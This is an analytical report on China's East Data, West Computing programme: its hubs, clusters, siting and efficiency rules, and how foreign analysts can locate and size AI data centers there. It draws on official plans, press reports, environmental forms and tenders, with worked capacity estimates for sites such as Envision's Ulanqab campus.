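# China's State-Planned Computing Hubs: How Well Foreign Governments Can Locate and Size Them

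## The programme and the terms needed to measure it

East Data, West Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese state programme, launched in February 2022, that steers data centers into eight regions called hubs, several of them in the energy-rich interior. Within the hubs, officials designated ten smaller areas, called clusters, where they want large data centers to be located. Most of the demand for computing comes from the crowded east, where land and energy are running short. The west has plenty of both, so the planners decided to send data west for processing. Tianyi Cloud, the cloud arm of the state carrier China Telecom, ranked the programme fourth in a series of giant schemes in *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022), after those that carry water, gas and electricity across the country.

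Foreign governments have practical reasons to know where these data centers are and what they hold. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and officials who enforce such controls need to know whether a particular company has chips it should not have. Analysts who assess China as a rival care more about the country's total computing capacity than about any one building, because the total limits how large a model Chinese developers can train and how many copies they can run. This knowledge could also support confidence-building measures, in which states share information to reassure each other, as the Cold War blocs did when they agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. If Washington and Beijing ever exchanged figures on AI computing, each would want a way to check the other's.

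Locating a data center means finding its coordinates and identifying its owner. Sizing it means estimating how much power its computers can draw, how many chips of each kind they contain, and how much computing those chips can do. An analyst can succeed at one and fail at the other. The private landlord VNET has an AI data center at Huailai, near Beijing. Data Center Map's *VNET Huailai Campus* names the owner but places the site only "within 24 km" of a railway station. By contrast, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) published a list of planned data centers that gives the applicant, address and design power of each but has no column for chips.

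### From the 2021 plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

The programme's founding document is *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, an implementation plan for "computing hubs" from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and three other central bodies. It built on a 2020 guiding opinion. According to 劉 (2021), an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho's research arm, the plan is document number 709 of 2021, adopted on 24 May and published on 26 May.

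The plan groups the hubs by the work they are meant to do. Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area and Chengdu-Chongqing have many users, so they were to spread data centers from their cities into the surrounding areas. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia have renewable energy and a suitable climate, so they were to take work that is not urgent from across the country: back-end processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. In the starting phase, a hub could have at most two clusters if it crossed provincial borders and one if it lay within a single province. Signals between a cluster and its users should generally take no more than 20 milliseconds one way. City centers kept small data centers for work that needs 10 milliseconds or less, such as high-frequency trading.

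AI is hardly mentioned in this scheme. Inference (running a finished model) appears once, in a list of jobs that need a quick response, and model training does not appear. The division of labour still turned out to suit training. A standards official quoted in People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) includes large-model training among the tasks that can be queued, so it can be done at a remote site.

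China approved the hubs in two batches. According to Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters*, the NDRC announced the four western ones in December 2021 and added the others later. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2022) reported the second batch as "four separate statements". Accounts differ on whether the programme has three eastern hubs or four. Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West* counts Chengdu-Chongqing as western, which is geographically correct, while the 2021 plan groups it with the eastern hubs because of its demand.

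Many data centers in the interior were partly empty. Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center, a government institute, told 杨 and 何 (2022, *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*) that filling vacant racks in central and western China was also one of the programme's starting points. So some places already had data centers when they were designated as hubs. China Telecom had been building its Guizhou campus since 2013, whereas Qingyang in Gansu had no large server halls when it was designated.

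AI became central to the policy in 2023. That year the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (available in English from CSET), which promotes "intelligent computing" and sets yearly targets up to 2025 in an appendix. At the end of the year, five ministries published an opinion on deepening East Data, West Computing. They wanted a single national computing network that could schedule work across ordinary servers, AI chips and supercomputers in different regions.

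The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026-30, keeps both aims and adds a "multi-tier" system of computing infrastructure. A sector plan of August 2026, described in People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026), lists the tiers as national hubs, regional centers and small "edge" sites near users. It also calls for clusters of 10,000 to more than 100,000 AI chips, and for national capacity to grow more than fivefold by 2030. (Here "cluster" means a set of chips working together, but in the rest of this report it means one of the ten areas.) The tiers give regional centers outside the hubs an official place in the plan, which both helps and hinders anyone searching from outside China.

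### The map and the siting rules

Each cluster has a start-up zone, the named district or industrial park where construction was to begin. The fullest list is in *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (李, 王 and colleagues, 2024), an index of how green the hubs' computing is. Tsinghua University published it with an institute that has Horinger in its name, and Horinger New Area ranks first. This is a reason to be wary of the scores, but it gives little reason to doubt the place names.

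| Hub | Cluster | Start-up zone |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Huailai County; Zhangbei County; Xuanhua District |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone | Qingpu District (Shanghai); Wujiang District (Suzhou); Jiashan County (Jiaxing) |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Jiujiang District; Yijiang District; Wuwei City |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Shaoguan High-Tech Zone |
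| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Shuangliu District; Pidu District; Jianyang City (all Chengdu) |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Chongqing | Shuitu New City in Liangjiang New Area; Bishan section of the Western Science City; Chongqing Economic and Technological Development Zone |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Gui'an Electronic Information Industrial Park |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Horinger New Area; Jining Big Data Industrial Park |
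| Gansu | Qingyang | Xifeng data and information industry zone |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Western Cloud Base, Zhongwei Industrial Park |

That makes 21 named places, a very short list for a country of China's size. Some narrow a search much more than others. The place named for the Zhongwei cluster is a single industrial park, while the one named for Zhangbei is a whole county. The Horinger cluster is split between two locations, because its Jining park belongs to another city, Ulanqab.

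Several rules push large data centers towards these zones. The Inner Mongolia government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) assigns new data centers of 3,000 standard racks or more, in principle, to the Horinger cluster and denies policy support to projects elsewhere. The Gansu government's *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* (2022) had already set the same rule for Qingyang, and it barred cities and counties from offering cheap land or tax breaks to new data centers outside the cluster. These rules are incentives, and "in principle" leaves room for exceptions, so a company willing to pay full price could presumably build elsewhere. The size rule doesn't apply to centers below the threshold.

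Other rules cover occupancy, the share of a data center's racks that hold equipment, and power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power its computers use. A PUE of 1.25 means that cooling and other overheads add a quarter to the computers' power use. 李 and colleagues give PUE ceilings of 1.3 for the hubs and 1.25 for the clusters. The NDRC and its partners tightened these in *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 Chinese government action plan for greener data centers. By the end of 2025, new large data centers nationwide had to have a PUE of no more than 1.25, and projects in the hubs no more than 1.2. The plan also set a national occupancy target of 60 percent. Under the plan, cities whose data centers were less than half full a year or more after opening should in principle plan no new clusters or large centers. The plan also called for the hub regions to supply at least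 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity, so up to 40 percent could be elsewhere.

The PUE ceiling makes an outside analyst's work slightly easier. If a hub project complies with the 1.2 ceiling, at least 83 percent of the electricity it uses reaches the computers, so analysts can estimate the computers' power use from total power with little error. However, at the end of 2023 the Gui'an zone still averaged 1.3, above the cluster ceiling of the time, according to 李 and colleagues, while Horinger New Area averaged 1.21.

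### Who plans, who builds and who owns

The central government planned the hubs but owns few of the buildings in them. The NDRC leads the programme together with the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Energy Administration. The National Data Administration joined more recently and is in charge of linking the hubs into one network. These bodies choose the hubs, set the ceilings and judge provincial proposals. Under the 2021 plan, they could also help projects inside a cluster obtain energy quotas, the official allowances for energy use.

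Provinces and cities draft the hub plans, zone the land, arrange the electricity and approve individual projects. When ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, wanted to build in Horinger, the new area's land planning committee approved the design, according to China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024). Local governments also set targets, which can be easy to misread. Under the Chongqing government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), the city aims to be able to "schedule" 100,000 petaFLOPS of AI computing by 2027. The same document promotes a Chongqing computing base in Xinjiang, about two thousand kilometers away and outside the hub map, so part of that capacity may well be there.

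Companies build the data centers in the clusters. All three state telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run large campuses there. Huawei supplies AI chips and also owns data centers, and China Services Info's *Huawei Cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* puts the planned size of its Horinger site at over a million servers. Alibaba operates in Zhangbei. Private landlords such as VNET and Chindata put up buildings and rent space in them to others. Chindata has a 75 MW site at Huailai (Data Centre Magazine, 2025).

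"Owner" can therefore mean the landlord, the firm that bought the servers, or the customer who uses them, and these can be different companies at one address. An Alibaba data center in Zhangbei carries the name of a data center company, 数据港, alongside Alibaba's. In Zhongwei, a Chinese firm, 西云数据, operates Amazon's cloud region. For export controls, the owner and user of the chips matter most, and the company named on the site may be neither. A building's location in a cluster also doesn't show that it holds AI chips. For example, Apple keeps iCloud data in Ulanqab, and several of China's big state banks have their backup centers in Horinger.

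### Units, with a small example

Chinese planning documents count racks, the cabinets that hold servers. The "standard rack" is in effect a unit of power, but its size varies. It is 2.5 kW in Gansu's rules and 6 kW in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知* (2021), so 3,000 standard racks are 7.5 MW in Gansu and 18 MW in Shanghai. The Alibaba site in Zhangbei has 3,000 physical cabinets and can power 37 MW of equipment, about 12 kW per cabinet. The same rack count can therefore represent power capacities that differ about fivefold, and it does not show what equipment the racks hold.

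A safer measure is IT power, the electrical power in megawatts available to a site's computers. It excludes cooling and other overheads, and it differs from the rating of the electrical equipment. The Zhangbei site, for example, has 51,000 kVA of distribution capacity for 37 MW of computers, a ratio of almost 1.4, although its PUE is below 1.2. Spare capacity for breakdowns probably explains most of the gap.

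Computing capacity is measured in FLOPS, or calculations per second. One petaFLOPS (PFLOPS, or just "P" in Chinese documents) is a million billion FLOPS, and one EFLOPS, the unit used for the official totals, is a thousand PFLOPS. Intelligent computing means computing done on AI chips, as opposed to general-purpose servers or scientific supercomputers. Published breakdowns by type are not always reliable. For example, 李 and colleagues report that Horinger New Area has 2,553 PFLOPS, of which 600 are "advanced" (AI and supercomputing), but they give the advanced share as 37.5 percent when 600 is 23.5 percent of 2,553.

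Analysts commonly use Nvidia's H100 AI chip as a yardstick. Nvidia rates each H100 at about one PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, a precision common in AI training, so 1,000 of them provide about 1 EFLOPS. Each chip needs roughly 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and the network, so 1,000 need about 1.4 MW of IT power, or about 1.7 MW from the grid at a PUE of 1.2. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak speed of one H100, so 1,000 chips with half that speed would be 500 H100e, though they might draw just as much power. The measure ignores differences in memory, networking and software.

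The number of chips needed to reach 1 EFLOPS depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A thousand H100s reach about 1 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, about 2 in 8-bit and less than 0.07 in ordinary 32-bit. *名词解释*, a glossary on the Beijing city government's website, defines EFLOPS without naming a precision and equates one EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or 500,000 server processors. A Tianhe-2A peaks at about 0.1 EFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, so five would reach only about 0.5, and the glossary's comparison seems to be based on 32-bit. In that case, 1 EFLOPS would take about 15,000 H100s instead of 1,000.

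The published facts about ByteDance's Volcano Engine site in Horinger allow only a rough estimate of its computing capacity. China Daily reported that the first phase includes four data center buildings, a 110 kV substation and 100 MW of rack power. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is enough power for about 71,000 H100s, or 71 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips were half as fast for the same power, the capacity would be about 36,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If half the racks were also used for storage, it would fall to about 18,000 H100e. These estimates are based on a design that a committee approved in 2024, and the built site may differ.

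Planned capacity, built capacity and installed chips are different quantities, and Chinese sources often state planned capacity in the present tense. 李 and colleagues twice describe China Mobile's campus in Hohhot as providing 204,000 standard racks. In their third mention of the campus, they explain that this is the plan for 18 halls, and that the eight halls built so far have room for 21,400 racks, with 15,300 in place. Eight of 18 halls should hold far more than a tenth of the planned racks, so the plan probably counts standard racks while the total for the built halls counts physical cabinets. Neither total gives the number of AI chips.

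## Where the data centers were built, compared with the plan

The hub list saves an analyst time only if most of China's AI capacity is in the places it names and those places are small enough to search. Counted as whole provinces, the eight hubs cover about a third of China. Ruling out the rest helps less than it seems, because much of it is desert and high plateau where nobody would look first. The clusters within the hubs are more useful. *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), from CAICT, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, names 13 cities where the clusters lie. Together these cities cover about 300,000 square kilometers, or 3 percent of China. That is still the size of Italy, partly because Chinese "cities" include a lot of countryside (Chongqing alone is about as big as Austria). The start-up zones are smaller, although Zhangbei County alone covers over 4,000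 square kilometers.

It is harder to establish how much of the capacity is inside these areas. The 60 percent of new capacity in the 2024 action plan was only a target, and later official accounts suggest that capacity is concentrating in the hubs but don't give the share reached. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes an "8+10+3" layout of eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. The National Data Administration's annual report found that computing infrastructure became "increasingly concentrated" in 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a summary by CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council. An outsider therefore has to estimate the hubs' share from provincial figures and from sites whose location is known.

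### The argument that the westward shift is an illusion

In a July 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, Irene and Nick disputed the idea that Chinese computing has moved west. They argued that most of the capacity has gone to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Their main evidence is a ranking of provinces from 2025 CAICT data. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu come first, followed by Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong.

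This ranking helps anyone who only wants to find the data centers, because all of the ten provinces but Shanxi and Shandong lie wholly or partly in hub regions. Three of the hubs are in the east, so a new data center in Hebei that serves Beijing counts towards the hubs' share. The official claim that most new capacity goes to the hubs and ChinaTalk's claim that most of it stays near the big eastern cities can therefore both be true. Irene and Nick similarly observe that only four of the eight hubs are really remote. A reader who replied on ChinaTalk objected that "west" in Chinese economic policy often means less-developed regions, wherever they are. That would make the programme less of a failure by its own standards, but the places to look for data centers would be the same.

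Irene and Nick don't give the unit for the CAICT ranking, which they present as showing where China's chips are, and the ranking fits badly with figures from the provinces. Guizhou passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025, more than 90 percent of it intelligent computing, according to Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026). Jiangsu, one place above Guizhou in the ranking, had only 65.5 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of that year, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). The same release puts Jiangsu second in a "comprehensive computing power index". If the CAICT ranking comes from a similar index, it orders provinces by a score rather than by their number of chips. The ranking could also use data from before Guizhou's capacity nearly tripled.

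Old data is a problem in any case, because China's intelligent computing capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026. Capacity in June 2025 was little more than a third of the total a year later. CAICT acknowledges in its report that traditional government statistics have trouble keeping up with the growth, which leaves officials without a clear baseline for the country's capacity.

### Why companies might stay near the cities

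Irene and Nick also argue that the economics never favored the west as much as the planners thought. The NDRC justified the programme by saying that electricity can account for 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But operating costs exclude construction and chips, which make up most of the cost of AI infrastructure. Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk colleague, estimated that electricity accounts for about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400 MW facility over three years.

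The NDRC's percentage is realistic for what it measures. China Mobile's intelligent computing center in Hohhot paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025, more than 70 percent of its operating expenses, according to a city press release cited in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. For a company choosing a site, though, the savings from low prices are small next to the capital cost, at least over the first three years. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that low prices in Ulanqab can save a 1 GW data center 5 billion yuan a year, or about $740 million. The landlord VNET has a campus in the same city, and the research group Epoch AI's directory entry for it, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), puts its capital cost at $8.4 billion for 221 MW of IT power. At that rate 1 GW would cost about $38 billion,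 and three years of savings would come to roughly 6 percent of it.

Cheap electricity is worth having, but a company that buys its own chips wouldn't accept much inconvenience to get it. The lower price would matter much more to a landlord that owns the building but none of the chips.

Latency is one such inconvenience. Irene and Nick cite a March 2026 report in Communications Weekly, a newspaper under the industry ministry, which found many eastern companies reluctant to move their work west because of the delay. This is a fair objection to Gansu or Ningxia, but much less so to Ulanqab, which is 350 km from Beijing and less than two hours away by high-speed train. Its network delay is about 4 milliseconds, and the 2021 plan allows 20. The best-known success of the "western" programme therefore nearly fits ChinaTalk's description of computing on the edge of a big city. When Sinocities' *Mapping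 China's inland data centers* reviewed announced projects using a 2024 dataset, the more distant clusters had done less well. Qingyang was then one of the smaller clusters, and Zhongwei was both small and slow to develop.

The argument from skilled labor seems weaker. Irene and Nick quote a 2021 industry report that placed 87.5 percent of data center staff in North, East and South China. But in the usual Chinese division of the country, North China includes Inner Mongolia, so the figure doesn't distinguish Ulanqab from Beijing. Prefabrication also reduces the need for specialists on site. Caixin Global reports that builders can deliver a modular AI data center in Ulanqab in 100 days.

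ChinaTalk's argument fits existing data centers better than those still to come. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found more than half of China's pipeline of data center projects is now in the north and northwest. The firm expects this region to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centers as the top source of capacity by 2028. But it says the region has "a much smaller operating fleet" today and could hold about a third of national live capacity in 2030, which would still leave most of it elsewhere.

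The Chinese government still appears to want data centers in the west. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in July that the government now also wants them there to use up surplus wind and solar power. If the policy works, a map of spare renewable electricity may become as good a guide to new sites as the hub list.

### Inner Mongolia and Ulanqab

The hub list works best in Inner Mongolia. In May 2026 the region had 297 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, about a seventh of China's total, according to Yuan and Guo (2026), in *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge*. The Horinger cluster had 273 of them. That puts 92 percent of the region's AI computing in two cities, Hohhot and Ulanqab, which occupy about 6 percent of its land. (The cluster figure may well include everything in the two cities, in which case some of the capacity is outside the designated parks.)

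This growth is very fast, but the rest of the country has grown about as fast. China Daily (2025) reported in July that Inner Mongolia ranked first nationally, with 116 EFLOPS of AI computing. The June 2026 national total of 2,185 EFLOPS and the 177 percent growth rate imply a national total of about 790 EFLOPS at that time. The region's share was therefore about 15 percent in mid-2025 and about 14 percent in May 2026. If the region and the ministry count in the same way, Inner Mongolia has roughly kept its share of national computing and has not drawn computing away from other provinces.

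Ulanqab has become the region's main draw for data centers. Published counts vary widely because they measure different things. Caixin Global reports 84 projects by the end of 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*, reports 109 projects signed by October 2026 in the Chahar High-Tech zone, with 22 under construction. According to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*, someone driving through the zone can see more than thirty data centers. The thirty-odd visible data centers and the 22 projects under construction are the useful figures for someone working from satellite images, because some signed projects may never go ahead and several projects can be phases of one campus.

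Ulanqab also has the most striking example of planned capacity that could be mistaken for built capacity. On 6 August 2026 the green technology company Envision opened its Galaxy Campus there. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) lists a planned total capacity of 2 GW and an area of 120,000 square meters. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the campus is designed for one million PFLOPS and has room for up to a million AI chips.

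"Completed" can at most mean that a first part of Envision's campus is running. One million PFLOPS is 1,000 EFLOPS, almost half of all the intelligent computing that China reported in June and more than five times the 190 EFLOPS that Zhang gives for the whole of Ulanqab in late October, well after the campus opened. Electricity figures support the same conclusion. Data centers in the city used about 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, an average of some 920 MW. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) cites local estimates of 9 billion kWh for the whole year, which leaves about 5 billion for the second half, or an average of 1,130 MW. The city's data centers were therefore expected to draw only about 210 MW more than in the first half, while Envision's campus alone would need 2,000 MW at full load.

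Other plans for the city are similar in size. Global Times reports that the AI company DeepSeek wants to add 1 GW there. An analyst who added up announcements would count several gigawatts in Ulanqab, most of it unbuilt.

### Known sites and the start-up zones

A stricter test is whether large sites fall inside the start-up zones. Epoch AI's search for Chinese AI data centers provides some candidates for this test. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, identify Huawei's campus at Horinger as one of the largest in the country. Of the other sites they reviewed, only VNET's in Ulanqab and a Huawei site in Wuhu seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. Alibaba's older data centers in Zhangbei are also candidates.

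Data centers were also built in two places near the planned zones but outside them. In Pinghu, between Shanghai and Hangzhou, a company called Runze had 46 EFLOPS in operation at a single address by the time of CAICT's 2025 report, equal to about 6 percent of the national total for March 2025. Pinghu is part of the city of Jiaxing, but the city's start-up zone is the neighboring county of Jiashan. Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centers, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). It is in Hebei and so in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub, but that hub's only cluster is at Zhangjiakou, on the opposite side of Beijing.

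| Site | Start-up zone in the same cluster or hub | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | Horinger New Area | Inside |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Jining Big Data Industrial Park | In the Chahar zone; probably inside or close by |
| Huawei, Wuhu | Jiujiang District; Yijiang District; Wuwei City | In the cluster's city; exact district unclear |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Zhangbei County | Inside |
| Runze, Pinghu | Jiashan County | Outside, in the next county |
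| 36 data centers, Langfang | Huailai County; Zhangbei County; Xuanhua District | Outside, in another city |

All six sites in the table are inside a hub, but only two are certainly inside a start-up zone. In Inner Mongolia, an analyst who searched only the places named in the plan would probably find most of the important sites. Around Beijing and Shanghai, the same method would miss major sites, because many towns have land with good connections and companies have less reason to gather in one park.

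The plan may not have caused all of this pattern, because officials seem to have picked a place that companies already liked. Huawei was discussing a data center in Ulanqab in 2013, Apple signed an agreement there in 2018 and Alibaba Cloud opened its first project there in 2020, all before the programme began. Later investors do mention Ulanqab's hub status, and Envision gave it as one of its reasons for building there. The hub list is useful for finding data centers either way, but if it mostly follows companies' preferences, it will go out of date when those preferences change.

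### The selection effect

The largest sites Epoch AI found are in hubs, but these examples are a weak test of the map because they provide little evidence about the rest of China. Cottier and Bye describe their work as a broad search "across major hubs", followed by a closer look at several of the top contenders. Such a search could find every very large AI site in the hubs, but it would give the same result whether China had no such sites elsewhere or just as many.

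It is still some evidence, because a huge campus in an unlisted province would probably have attracted news coverage, and researchers who follow Chinese data centers would have had a fair chance of noticing it. However, publicity is biased toward the hubs. Most of the figures for Ulanqab come from local officials who want to attract investors, and a hub address is part of their sales pitch. A company that builds outside the hubs, without the policy support, has less reason to invite reporters. Sinocities mentions one such case, a very large Chindata site near Datong in Shanxi, a province with no hub.

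The number of chips Epoch AI has not yet located gives an idea of how much this kind of search could miss. Cottier and Bye estimate that 11 percent of all Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips had been installed at the Horinger campus by August 2026. The other 89 percent were at other sites or awaiting installation. Some are surely in Ulanqab and Wuhu, but a list of the biggest sites in the hubs can't show where the rest are.

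One way to avoid the problem is to start with the operators. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators and totaling more than 24 GW. They also conclude that the policy and the demand for AI are moving the industry inland. Their list includes an operator's data centers wherever they are, though it will miss operators the researchers don't know about. Because they did not start with the hub map, their finding is better evidence of a real shift than any number of large sites found by searching the hubs.

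## What planning and project documents reveal

A company that wants to build a data center in China has to go through several government offices, and some of the paperwork is published online. These documents can show where a site will be long before construction is visible in satellite images. This section mainly follows Envision's campus in Ulanqab, because the press described it as a finished 2 GW facility while the company's official papers give quite different numbers. The last two steps of the process need examples from other sites.

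| Document | Who issues it | Usually public? | What it can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| National or provincial plan | NDRC; provincial government | Yes | Areas, size thresholds, incentives |
| Project filing (备案) | Development zone or city approval office | In part | Owner, date, project code, investment, sometimes chip type |
| Energy-conservation review (节能审查) | Development-and-reform or approval department | Apparently seldom | Annual energy use, efficiency |
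| Environmental form (环境影响报告表) | A consultant writes it; an ecology bureau approves it | Yes, sometimes with gaps | Address or coordinates, electrical load, schedule |
| Tender | The buyer | Often, if the buyer is state-owned | Number of servers, chip type, price |
| Completion filing (竣工验收备案) | Local construction authority | Sometimes, through local news | Date the building was finished |

### Provincial plans and project filings

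National and provincial plans are public, but they name areas rather than projects. They can still help explain the numbers in later project documents. For example, under the Inner Mongolia government's 2024 opinion on the Horinger cluster, an AI computing center with at least 10 billion yuan of investment and more than 10,000 PFLOPS can get a renewable-energy quota. A developer whose planned project falls slightly short of these thresholds has a reason to round up, although the center must be running before it gets the quota.

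The company then registers its project with the local investment authority. Envision registered its project with the Chahar High-Tech zone on 26 January 2025, under the code 2501-150982-89-04-953605. The first block of the code is the year and month, and the second identifies the area. An outsider may never see the filing, but the code reappears in later documents, so an analyst can use it to check whether two announcements are about the same project.

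### The energy-conservation review

Under Inner Mongolia's 2025 rules on energy-conservation reviews, a company can't start construction until the authorities have issued an opinion on the project's energy use, and it can't operate a building built without one. A draft of the rules assigns the reviews to development-and-reform or administrative-approval departments at each level of government. These departments assess the project's expected energy consumption, its energy efficiency and, under the new rules, its carbon emissions.

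An energy review opinion that stated annual energy use would probably be the best single document for sizing a data center, but these opinions seem hard to obtain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), its entry for that campus, draws on satellite images, company disclosures and estimates of chip supply, but not on an energy review.

If an analyst does find an annual figure, it is easy to convert. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 billion kWh a year is an average of 114 MW. A national figure shows what this average can hide. CAICT and Horinger New Area (2024), in *中国绿色算力发展研究报告*, reported that the 8.1 million standard racks in use in China at the end of 2023 consumed 150 billion kWh a year:

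150 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 17.1 million kW, or 17,100 MW

Average power was 2.1 kW per rack, including cooling. At a PUE of 1.4, the computers would have drawn about 1.5 kW of that, although a standard rack under Gansu's rules can supply 2.5 kW. Because average power can be well below the power available to a site's computers, an analyst who treats the two as equal will underestimate the site's size.

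The gap may be narrower for AI servers. The broker Guosen Securities (2024), in *新型智算中心改造系列报告二*, calculated that a server with eight H100 chips uses 97,338 kWh a year, or 11.1 kW on average, if it runs at 80 percent load in a building with a PUE of 1.25. Because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the site's average power equals the full power of its computers. On the same assumptions, a data center that used 1 billion kWh a year would hold about 10,300 such servers, or 82,000 H100s. It would hold fewer if some of the electricity went to storage or ordinary servers.

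### Two environmental forms

Environmental forms are easier to find because ecology bureaus post them online. A data center needs one, and so does the large substation that supplies it, mainly because of noise and electromagnetic fields. The substation's form can be more useful for sizing the data center, because the consultant has to explain why the site needs so much electricity.

The form for Envision's substation, dated December 2025, concerns a "zero-carbon AI computing industrial park" that appears to be the campus Envision later opened under the name Galaxy. It gives the coordinates of the substation's center and four corners to a thousandth of an arc-second, or about three centimeters. A village is 123 meters to the east, and Envision's wind turbine factory is to the north. The land is in a part of the zone meant for equipment manufacturing, so someone who searched only the areas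 set aside for data centers would have missed it. The consultants mapped the local vegetation using free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, which Epoch AI also uses to spot land clearing for new data centers.

The form lists a total load of about 480 MW for the campus, with 160 MW due in 2026 and 320 MW in 2027. That is less than a quarter of the 2 GW in the press reports, although Envision may have added phases since. At a PUE of 1.2 and 1.4 kW per chip, 160 MW could power about 95,000 H100s, and the full 480 MW about 290,000.

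The dates don't fit well either. In late December 2025, Envision had not yet broken ground on the first phase, and the data center's own environmental form was still awaiting approval. The consultants expected work on the substation to last from March to September 2026, but Envision opened the campus on 6 August. The builders may have finished early, or the campus may have opened with a temporary power supply and few servers running.

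A site's transformer capacity can be much larger than its load. Capacity is measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and one MVA is close to a megawatt for this purpose. Envision planned two 160 MVA transformers for a 160 MW first phase, presumably so that one could carry the whole load if the other failed. An analyst who knew only the transformer capacity could easily have estimated the site at twice its planned size.

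A July 2026 form for a substation in Datong, Shanxi province, is much less informative. It covers the third phase of a data center base in Yanggao County, outside the hub map. The public version omits the coordinates and contact details, but this does little to hide the location because the form still includes the names of the base and town and the project code. The size is harder to establish. One part of the form lists three 180 MVA transformers, with space for a fourth, but the noise and oil-spill calculations assume 150 MVA each, so the total is either 540 or 450 MVA. If the load is half of that, as in Envision's first phase, the new phase would need about 225 to 270 MW.

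The consultant seems to have copied parts of the Datong form from other projects. Some passages place the site in a different district, one names another substation, and several describe extending an existing substation, although this one is new. The form appears on an official website with these mistakes uncorrected. Neither form gives the type of chip or the annual energy use.

### How US permits compare

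In the United States, analysts get similar information from air-quality permits, which data centers normally need because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a permit gives at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to cover the site's peak power, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to the site's size. But some install much less, especially at the largest AI data centers, and then the permit leads to an underestimate. The applications often include many other details, such as blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings.

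Analysts have also used American permits to test their methods. Epoch AI estimated that the cooling towers on a Google building in Omaha could remove 210.5 MW of heat, based on the towers' size. A permit document listed their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same figure. Even a few such documents for Chinese sites would be very valuable.

Envision's form is in one respect better than a typical air permit, because it gives the expected load of each phase directly. The main American advantage is probably that such documents are more numerous and easier to search. Many American local governments have online permit databases, which Epoch AI often searches with AI tools. But some don't publish their permits, and companies in both countries change their plans after filing them.

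### Tenders, loan records and completion notices

Tenders give more detail about chips than plans do, because a buyer usually has to specify the servers it wants. A contract award also shows that the project has moved beyond planning. State-owned companies generally have to advertise large purchases, but private companies can buy servers without announcing it. Analysts who rely on tenders will therefore learn more about the state carriers and local governments than about ByteDance or Alibaba.

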